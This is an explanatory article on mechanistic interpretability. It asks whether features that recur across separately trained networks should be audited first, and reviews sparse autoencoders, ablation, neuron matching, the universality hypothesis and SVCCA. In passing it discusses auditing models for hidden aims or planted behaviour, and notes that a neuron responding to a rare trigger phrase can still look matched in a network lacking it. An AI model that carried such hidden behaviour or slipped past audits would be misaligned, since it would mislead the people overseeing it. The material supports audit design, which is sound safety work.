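# Using agreement across independently trained networks to choose which internal features to audit

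## Internal features, safety audits and the proposal to rank by recurrence

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by computing a very large number of intermediate values. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those values represent and how the network uses them. One of its intended uses is the safety audit, a systematic search of a model for harmful tendencies, hidden aims or planted behaviour. A modern language model has far more internal features than anyone can examine, so it matters which ones an auditor examines first. Networks trained separately on similar data share some features, while other features appear in only one network. One suggestion is to start with the shared features.

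### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Many layers consist of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. The list of activations from a whole layer is called an activation vector. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this vector is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and any fixed weighting of the neurons (such as 0.6 of one minus 0.2 of another) is a direction in that space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers may read it from a single neuron, a direction, or the pattern of an attention head, a component that moves information from one word position to another.

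Many neurons represent more than one thing. If each represented only one, neurons would be the easiest units to audit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues attribute them to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also serve other purposes. For example, one InceptionV1 layer has a car neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This takes fewer neurons, and later layers can still tell cars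 from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if few are active at once. This is called superposition, and it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature.

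If features lie along directions, and there are more of them than neurons, an auditor needs a way to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. In the notation of Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

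Here $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is a list of strengths, longer than $\mathbf{x}$ itself, and the function $\sigma$ helps to keep most of them at zero. The columns $\mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2, \dots$ of the matrix $W_{dec}$ are the decoder directions. Leaving aside the constant $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$, the SAE therefore rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}_i.$$

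Training adjusts the matrices to minimise $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, $S$ penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. For a sentence from a French contract, an ideal result might be three units of "French text", two of "legal language" and zero of everything else. After training, people or language models label each direction by reading the passages on which it is strongest. A direction together with its strength on each input is a dictionary feature, and the full list of features is the dictionary.

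A dictionary describes the network imperfectly, so an auditor who reads only the dictionary will miss whatever it leaves out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists reconstruction errors among the faults of dictionaries, along with their dependence on the text they were trained on.

A feature can also be active without the network making any use of it. Ablation tests for use: researchers run the model on some text, run it again with the feature's contribution removed, and compare the outputs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, for instance, set a neuron's output to zero and measure the change in loss. For a language model, loss is the average, over all tokens (words or pieces of words), of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If an ablation halves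 that probability at some token, the loss there rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. They also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{w} p_i(w)\,\bigl[\ln p_i(w) - \ln q_i(w)\bigr],$$

where $p_i(w)$ and $q_i(w)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to token $w$ at position $i$ before and after the ablation, $N$ is the number of positions, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This figure also registers changes among the tokens that did not come next.

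A feature's causal importance is the size of the change in output. Both measures are averages over text, which matters for audits because an average can hide a large but rare effect. A feature that raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million, and does nothing elsewhere, moves the average by 0.00001. Redundancy can also hide importance. Barez and colleagues note that a weak effect may mean that other features carry the same concept, and the model may well have been using the removed feature.

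### The auditor's shortlist

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses published SAEs for one of Google's Gemma models, with about 16,000 features for each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. One person spending five minutes on each feature would need nearly eighteen years of full-time work. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. A language model can write the labels, which removes much of the reading, but checking whether a suspicious feature does what its label suggests still requires an intervention.

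Auditors therefore filter the features. For example, the SAE tool in *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, runs the target model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 most active features at each token of one layer. A language model then discards features that concern only syntax, as well as any token positions whose active features do not form a coherent group. The investigating agent sees the rest. This scheme ranks features by how strongly they activate in the one model under audit.

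Ranking by recurrence involves comparing a network with others of the same design trained from different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights and often the order of the data. For each unit in the first network, researchers look for the most similar unit in each of the others, called its match. A feature is recurring if it has a sufficiently close match in most of the other networks, and model-specific if it has none in any of them.

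Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if important features form repeatedly, a strategy for finding them is to "look for that which is universal". Even if only some features are universal, they say, those are likely to be more fundamental and researchers should prioritise them. They wanted to understand language models in general, whereas an audit examines one particular model and often looks for behaviour that only that model has. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) nonetheless moves in this direction. It uses a fixed set of sparse features as audit variables across a panel of models, whereas pairwise model diffing looks for what one model has and another lacks.

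### What recurrence might be a sign of

The proposal can rest on any of three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Recurring features may have a larger causal effect on the network's output. One could test this by ablating a set of recurring features and an equally large set of model-specific ones, from the same layer and similar in how often and how strongly they are active. A larger rise in loss for the recurring set would support the claim, and an equal or smaller rise would count against it. The sets need to be matched on activity because, if the gap disappears once they are, an auditor could rank features by activity in a single network without training several.

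Nandan and colleagues write that universality would offer "stable interpretability targets". This claim risks being circular, because a feature that has appeared in four retrained networks will quite likely appear in a fifth, which is little more than the definition of recurrence. A fairer test is whether recurrence predicts another kind of persistence, such as whether the feature survives further training of the same network. The claim fails if recurring features vanish during later training as often as other features do. If they survive more often, an auditor's notes on them will stay useful after the developer updates the model.

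One argument for studying recurring features is that an investigator's conclusions about them are more likely to be true. Song and colleagues argue that a feature which emerges in run after run is more likely to be a stable abstraction from the data than an accident of one run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) go further and call robustness across retrained networks a prerequisite for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems too large or too capable for people to check directly. Two results would support the argument: labels for recurring features predict activations on fresh text better than labels for other features do, and an intervention on a feature has the same effect when repeated on its match. Evidence that matched features often do different things would weaken it. Olah and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that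 a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would be highly correlated across images but still be different features.

An auditor has to distinguish between two kinds of accidental feature. A dictionary feature may be an accident of the SAE, in which case the auditor learns little about the model from it. Or it may be an accident of the network, which this training run happened to produce and another would not. A scientist looking for general laws can ignore accidents of the network, but an auditor has to consider them because people will use that particular network.

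### Four comparisons

Which kind of accident a comparison can expose depends on what differs between its two sides.

| Comparison | What differs | What both sides share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained dictionary | The SAE's random starting weights, often its data order | The network, and so every activation |
| Retrained network | The network's starting weights, often its data order | Architecture, training data and settings |
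| Different architecture | The design and starting weights, often size and data as well | At most the task and the training data |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | The later, specialised training | The base model's weights |

When two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds find the same feature, the feature is probably not an artifact of the SAE. Their agreement is not evidence about whether a second network would have the feature. The literature often conflates this comparison with retraining the network, which tests whether the feature recurs across networks.

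Retrained networks have independent starting weights and usually see their data in a different order, but they train on the same text, so any quirk in it can affect all of them in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make and use it to estimate how much similarity to expect under larger changes. If researchers use SAEs to find features, each network needs its own SAE, so a feature may lack a match either because the second network does not have it or because the second SAE failed to find it. Researchers can separate these causes only by also retraining the SAEs on each network. Decoder directions are directly comparable between two SAEs trained on one network, because both describe the same space, but two networks have different spaces. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained networks share features only up to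 a rotation of the coordinates, in which case a naive comparison of directions would miss features that are the same.

Agreement between different architectures is less common, but it also rules out the possibility that the feature is a by-product of one design. Disagreement is hard to interpret because the networks often differ in size, design and data all at once.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. When ten fine-tunes of one base model share a feature that the base already had, they inherited it, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to ten. They are independent only in what the later training added. This makes them poor evidence of recurrence but useful for model diffing, because a feature present in one fine-tune and absent from the base most likely came from the fine-tuning.

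### The universality hypothesis

The proposal rests on a more general conjecture. Olah and colleagues offered three "speculative claims" about neural networks, the last of which was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Earlier work had called this idea convergent learning, and they described their own evidence, a few low-level detectors that appeared in several image classifiers, as "anecdotal". They cared whether the hypothesis was true because that would determine how researchers could study networks. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and use it on every new model, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one.

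In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested both on a task where all the possible features can be listed mathematically in advance. One version uses the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and must output their combination, *ab*. It can do so by looking up a matrix for each input and multiplying the two matrices. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by the trace of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹, which is largest when *c* = *ab*. For this to work, the matrices must combine in the same way as the reorderings do. Mathematicians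 call such a set of matrices a representation, and this task has six basic ones, apart from a trivial one. Each gives a separate circuit, and a network can use any selection of them.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven tasks of this type, with four seeds each, and found the same matrix method in all of them, but the representations the networks used varied. Across 50 seeds on the five-object task, two representations called "sign" and "standard" appeared most often, three others appeared less often and one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, and some used more. This is weak universality but not strong universality, because the networks share a method but the features they learn depend partly on luck. The researchers concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general do the task.

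A ranking by recurrence would put both the sign and standard representations at the top of the list, but their causal importance differed by a factor of thousands in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely. Ablating the sign component of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, while ablating the standard component raised it to 7.55, worse than random guessing. The sign representation only records whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which leaves 60 of the 120 candidates tied. A network that learns one of the rarer representations uses it to compute its answers, but an auditor working down the list would reach it late. These are tiny networks trained on an artificial problem, and nobody has a complete list of possible features for a language model, so the case shows that recurrence can be a poor guide to importance, but not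 how often it is.

A late-2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still finds more support for weak universality than for strong. Attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak form, while the evidence for the strong form is less convincing, partly because it relies on measures of similarity that have proved fragile. Some apparent counterexamples to universality also look weaker now. An earlier study reported that networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, could learn circuits with nothing in common, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds equivalent geometry in them and argues that this reopens the question. Whether two networks have "the same" feature thus depends partly on the level of description used to compare them.

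## Matching individual neurons between two networks

The simplest unit to look for in a second network is a single neuron. Researchers match neurons by the inputs they respond to, because a neuron's position in its layer doesn't show where its counterpart might be. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so neuron 12 in one network has no special relation to neuron 12 in another.

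### From activations to partners

The procedure starts by running both networks on the same inputs and recording every neuron's activation on each one. The next step is to compute the correlation between each neuron *i* in the first network and each neuron *j* in the second:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over the inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Scale doesn't affect the result, so a neuron can match another perfectly even if its activations are ten times as large.

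The last step is to assign partners. Take an invented case with three neurons in each network and these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Free assignment matches each A neuron to the B neuron with which it has the highest correlation. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, A3 is matched to B2, and B3 is unmatched. One-to-one assignment allows each B neuron only one partner and maximizes the total correlation. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.25 = 2.05. Real layers have far too many possible pairings to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently.

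The choice of method can change which neurons count as recurring. If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.9, A2 is recurring under free assignment (0.90) but not under one-to-one assignment (0.85). With a threshold of 0.5, both methods count A1 and A2 as recurring, but not A3. If B2 had a correlation of only 0.10 with A1 and A2, the methods would disagree even at 0.5. The best one-to-one pairing would then match A2 with B3, at 0.20, and A2 would look model-specific even though B1 responds to nearly the same inputs. Free assignment is therefore better for an auditor who wants to know whether the second network has the feature at all.

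Free assignment can make a large network look similar to networks that are unlike each other. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives the example of two small networks, X and Y, whose neurons are uncorrelated, and a network Z, twice as large, that contains a counterpart for every neuron in both. Free assignment scores both X and Y as perfect matches for Z, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike. The paper proposes soft matching, in which each neuron can divide its weight among several partners, but every neuron in the other network must receive the same total weight. Z then scores 0.5 with each of the small networks. For two networks of equal size, soft matching reduces to one-to-one assignment.

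### Early results from image classifiers

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied both kinds of assignment to four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' design was close to that of AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier. All four reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so any internal differences did not come from one network learning the task better than another.

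In the first layer, correlations under free assignment ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched neurons to about 0.3 for the worst. Free assignment and one-to-one matching usually agreed on the partners of well-matched neurons. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. When they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relations, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

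Matching was much harder in deeper layers. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The first layer mostly detects edges and patches of colour, so the neurons that recurred most reliably were also some of the simplest.

A neuron without a single partner might still correspond to several neurons together. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict each target with an error of 0.235. The error was 0.170 without the penalty and 0.517 under the heaviest penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons was enough, with an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In the third to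 fifth layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the individual neurons that serve as basis vectors for them. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons, *u* and *v*, with equal variance, and another has $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Each pair can be computed exactly from the other, so both carry the same information. Yet no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, and a strict threshold would label all four model-specific.

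Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into an exact test. Let *X* be a group of neurons in one network and *Y* a group in the other, and let $\mathbf{z}_x$ be the list of neuron *x*'s activations over all inputs. The groups match if

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x| \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_y, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_y|$$

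for every *x* in *X* and *y* in *Y*. In words, weighted sums of the neurons in each group must reproduce every neuron in the other group with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with both whole layers and deletes any neuron that the other side cannot reproduce. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons to build from, so it repeats the check until nothing more drops out. The similarity of the two layers is the share of neurons that survive.

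Wang and colleagues trained sets of five networks of standard designs (VGG and ResNet) on two image datasets. Most convolutional layers, which detect patterns in patches of the image, had very low similarity between networks, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and some near the output were more similar, which the researchers attributed to the networks sharing the same input images and the same target outputs. Even in those layers, they found few matches between small groups of neurons, so single neurons almost never corresponded.

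This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 result, because Li and colleagues had good predictions only for the first two layers, and the 2018 test is much stricter. For activations centred on zero, a pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.5 has a relative error of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or about 0.87. A relative error of 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.87. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong way to compare them.

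### Whether neurons form a preferred basis

Neuron matching makes sense only if the directions of individual neurons are special. If any other set of axes would work equally well, each training run could learn different ones, and a search for matching neurons would fail even between networks that represent the same things. Measures that compare whole layers, such as SVCCA, ignore rotations of the axes, so they cannot show whether neuron directions are special.

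In a purely linear network, the axes are arbitrary. Such a network computes $W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$, and the second layer can undo any rotation $O$ of the first layer's output, since $W_2O^{-1}OW_1\mathbf{x} = W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately between the two layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second layer generally cannot undo a rotation applied before this function.

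Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that neurons' axes are not interchangeable with arbitrary ones. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated one layer before its nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining did not restore the lost accuracy, and error rose about as much as when the same layers were left with random, untrained weights.

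Separate training runs do not necessarily find the same axes. Brown and colleagues matched neurons one to one between retrained networks up to 32 times the normal width, and found that the average correlation between matched neurons hardly changed with width. In all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Wang and colleagues had also seen some similarity between untrained networks, and suggested that it arises because the starting weights all come from the same distribution. A correlation between trained neurons is therefore hard to interpret without a suitable baseline.

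The same experiments weakened an argument that wide networks converge on the same neurons. The argument relies on the finding that reordering one wide network's neurons to fit another's, then averaging their weights, can produce a network that performs nearly as well as the originals. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. Wide networks tolerate noise well, which explains much of the success of averaging.

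Neurons in the later layers matched much better when the two networks shared their early layers. The researchers copied the first two blocks of layers from a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from a different seed. Fine-tunes of one base model start with even more in common, so an auditor should expect many close matches between their neurons.

Khosla and Williams used a different baseline and got a more favourable result. They gradually rotated the axes of one trained network and measured how well its units matched those of another. The match was best with the original axes and declined steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed in seed, architecture or training data. The two findings are compatible because neurons can match better than random directions do and still be far from identical.

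Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that some neurons must match if a linear map (plus a constant) relates two networks' activations at each of two successive layers. With ReLU, a neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove that kink, so the second network must have one in the same place. Every neuron whose kink affects the next layer therefore has an exact partner, apart from scale. If the task cannot be solved with fewer than *m* such neurons in a layer of width *d*, at least a share *m/d* of the first network's neurons must match. For example, if a task needs 300 such neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% must match. They also prove versions for approximate linear relations, but the theorem guarantees little for networks with many spare neurons or with layers that are not close to linearly related.

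### Recurring neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues extended neuron matching to language models in 2024. They used five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds and recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens of text. The neurons were in the feed-forward layers, where GPT-2 applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. They compared each of the 98,304 neurons in one model with every neuron in the other four, which takes about 39 billion correlations, and did not require one-to-one matches.

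With so many candidates, the best correlation can be high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also computed each neuron's best correlation with the units of a randomly rotated layer. The rotation mixes the neurons but keeps almost all of the information in the layer, so it shows how good a match to expect if neurons were no more special than other directions. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

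$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where *M* is the set of the other four models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a rotated unit. They counted a neuron as universal, or recurring in the terms used here, if its excess was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is principled. It is a demanding one. A neuron with an average best match of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.35 would fail, with an excess of 0.45, although a close counterpart exists in the other models.

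About 1.3% of the neurons (1,253) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer recurring neurons, but size alone cannot explain these figures, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed matched fairly consistently across models, with an average gap of 0.105 between their best match in the most similar model and their best match in the least similar one. A neuron's closest match also tended to be at a similar depth.

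The recurring neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that represent a single feature. The researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test splits the tokens by a property, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the split explains.

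Most of the recurring neurons that researchers could classify fell into a few families. The most common respond to a single word or part of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to an individual letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters had at least one recurring neuron. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, or to the position in the text. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, and semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts such as medical abstracts, places in Japan or non-English text. In the later layers, nearly all the recurring neurons act directly on the prediction by raising or lowering the probability of a set of tokens. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Almost any model of English text would need features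 like these, so a list of recurring neurons gives an auditor a picture of general language processing but few leads on unusual behaviour.

Many recurring neurons also had near-duplicates within the same model. The researchers counted 105 neurons for the marker that opens a text. Free assignment counts each duplicate separately, so the 1,253 recurring neurons represent fewer than 1,253 distinct features. One possible explanation is that the duplicates share a common feature but each also represents different, rarer ones, which would barely lower their correlation. If two neurons agree on a feature that accounts for 99% of their variance and are unrelated in the rest, their correlation is still 0.99. A neuron that also responds to a rare trigger phrase could therefore have an almost perfect match in a network that does not respond to the phrase.

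Gurnee and colleagues took the low overall rate as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. Nandan and colleagues later applied the same method and threshold to five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens, to find recurring neurons for their ablation tests.

### Why a shared feature may have no matching neuron

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) explains why so few neurons match even when networks have features in common. Two networks can represent exactly the same features but mix them differently among their neurons. If one network gives each feature its own neuron, and a neuron in the second mixes *n* uncorrelated features equally, that neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the first network is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.58 for three features,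 0.5 for four and 0.45 for five. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the five-feature neuron even though the first network represents all five of its features.

To see whether training produces such differences, they built small networks that had to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and trained two of each size from different seeds. For almost every neuron, the mix of shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its closest counterpart in the other network. They then trained an SAE on each network and matched the SAE features instead of the neurons. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the 16- and 32-neuron pairs, and came close to 1 for the 32-neuron pair. It fell for the 8-neuron pair, probably because those two networks had learned few of the same features. SAE features also matched better than neurons in the deep layers of full-sized image classifiers.

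The newest evidence for language models concerns the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. Researchers have often assumed that its coordinates are arbitrary because no nonlinear function acts on them one by one. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched coordinates between a Pythia model and 12 others. They chose the matches on one set of sentences and scored them on another so that chance matches would not inflate the result. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. The correlation was 0.30 between two Pythia models that differed only in random seed.

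The gap between original and rotated axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, so it mostly comes from training. One possible cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinates as distinct. The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found gave a far closer match than the original axes, so most of what the models share does not lie along single coordinates.

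*SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.14 between matched residual-stream coordinates in different language models. The features of a single dictionary built for all the models reached about 0.9. Part of that difference arises because a shared dictionary gives every model the same list of features from the start.

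## Comparing whole layers with SVCCA and related measures

If networks share subspaces but not individual neurons, as Li and colleagues concluded, the natural thing to compare is the whole layer. The rotated pair of neurons from the previous section makes a convenient test case. Network A's two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and network B has

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

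B's neurons are also uncorrelated and have variance 1. Every correlation between one of A's neurons and one of B's is only about 0.71 in size, although the two pairs carry the same information. A good measure of similarity between layers should detect that shared information.

### SVCCA step by step

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis to compare whole layers. Like the subspace test of Wang and colleagues, the method treats a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' activation lists. It measures how closely two of these subspaces align, whereas the earlier test counts the neurons that pass a threshold.

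The first step is a singular value decomposition of each layer. Put the activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The decomposition $X = USV^\top$ gives a set of directions at right angles to one another, the principal components, in order of how much the activations vary along them. The variance along direction *i* is proportional to $s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the *i*-th diagonal entry of $S$. SVCCA keeps the smallest number *k* of directions for which

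$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2 \;\ge\; 0.99 \sum_i s_i^2$$

and discards the rest, on the assumption that directions with so little variance are mostly noise. (The appendix to the original paper sums the $s_i$ themselves, which keeps more directions.)

The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical technique. It finds a direction $\mathbf{a}$ in one reduced layer and a direction $\mathbf{b}$ in the other whose activations correlate as strongly as possible:

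$$\rho_1 = \max_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}} \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{XY}\,\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{XX}\,\mathbf{a}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^\top \Sigma_{YY}\,\mathbf{b}}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ hold the covariances within each layer, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds those between them. CCA then finds the most correlated pair among directions that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The canonical correlations of these pairs are the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, so one calculation gives them all. The outer factors rescale every direction to the same variance, so a direction that accounts for most of a layer's variance counts no more than one that barely made the 99% cut.

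Finally, SVCCA averages the correlations,

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i,$$

and so discards the information about which directions agreed.

In the example, each direction carries half of its layer's variance, so the first step removes nothing. Both $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are identity matrices, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XY} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

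Both are 1. The layers agree fully although no neuron has an exact partner.

Raghu and colleagues use another invented case to explain why they do not rely on CCA alone. Layer P has 50 dimensions. Layers Q and R each have 200, of which 50 align perfectly with P. The other 150 are noise in Q but useful in R, where they differ from P's. CCA gives the same correlations for P with Q as for P with R. If the noise has low variance, the first step of SVCCA reduces Q to 50 dimensions and leaves R at 200, which exposes the difference. But the average correlation between P and R is still a perfect 1, even though R has 150 useful directions that P lacks, because the sum is divided by the size of the smaller layer.

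Some architectures resemble the rotation example more closely than others. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi rules the example out when linear maps relate two successive layers and the network makes real use of each neuron's nonlinearity. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) tested three ways of aligning networks trained from different seeds: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole space, and applying any linear map. Rotation did nearly as well as an arbitrary linear map in image classifiers and in small Pythia language models. In convolutional networks, reordering also worked fairly well, but less so after a random rotation of one network's axes. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the random rotation made no detectable difference, so individual coordinates matched no better than arbitrary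 directions.

### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study how a convolutional network and a residual network (one with connections that skip over layers) learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At many points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier, except at the very top of the network. Recurrent networks showed a similar order. They then tried freezing layers one after another during training, starting from the input, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

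A layer that has settled in this sense can still change substantially. SVCCA ignores rotations, so individual neurons may keep changing what they represent within a fixed subspace. An auditor's notes on those neurons could become outdated while the layer's score stays at 1.

These comparisons are between earlier and later versions of a single network. For separately trained image classifiers, Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the eventual agreement appeared within the first epoch, or pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Agreement between Pythia models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. Kapoor and colleagues infer that shared inputs and architecture drive most of the convergence. This fits poorly with the view, formalised by Yamins and Nayebi, that networks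 converge because a hard task has few good solutions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss later, subtler convergence. If the measures have not missed any, a high score mainly reflects what networks learn early and gives little information about abilities that appear later.

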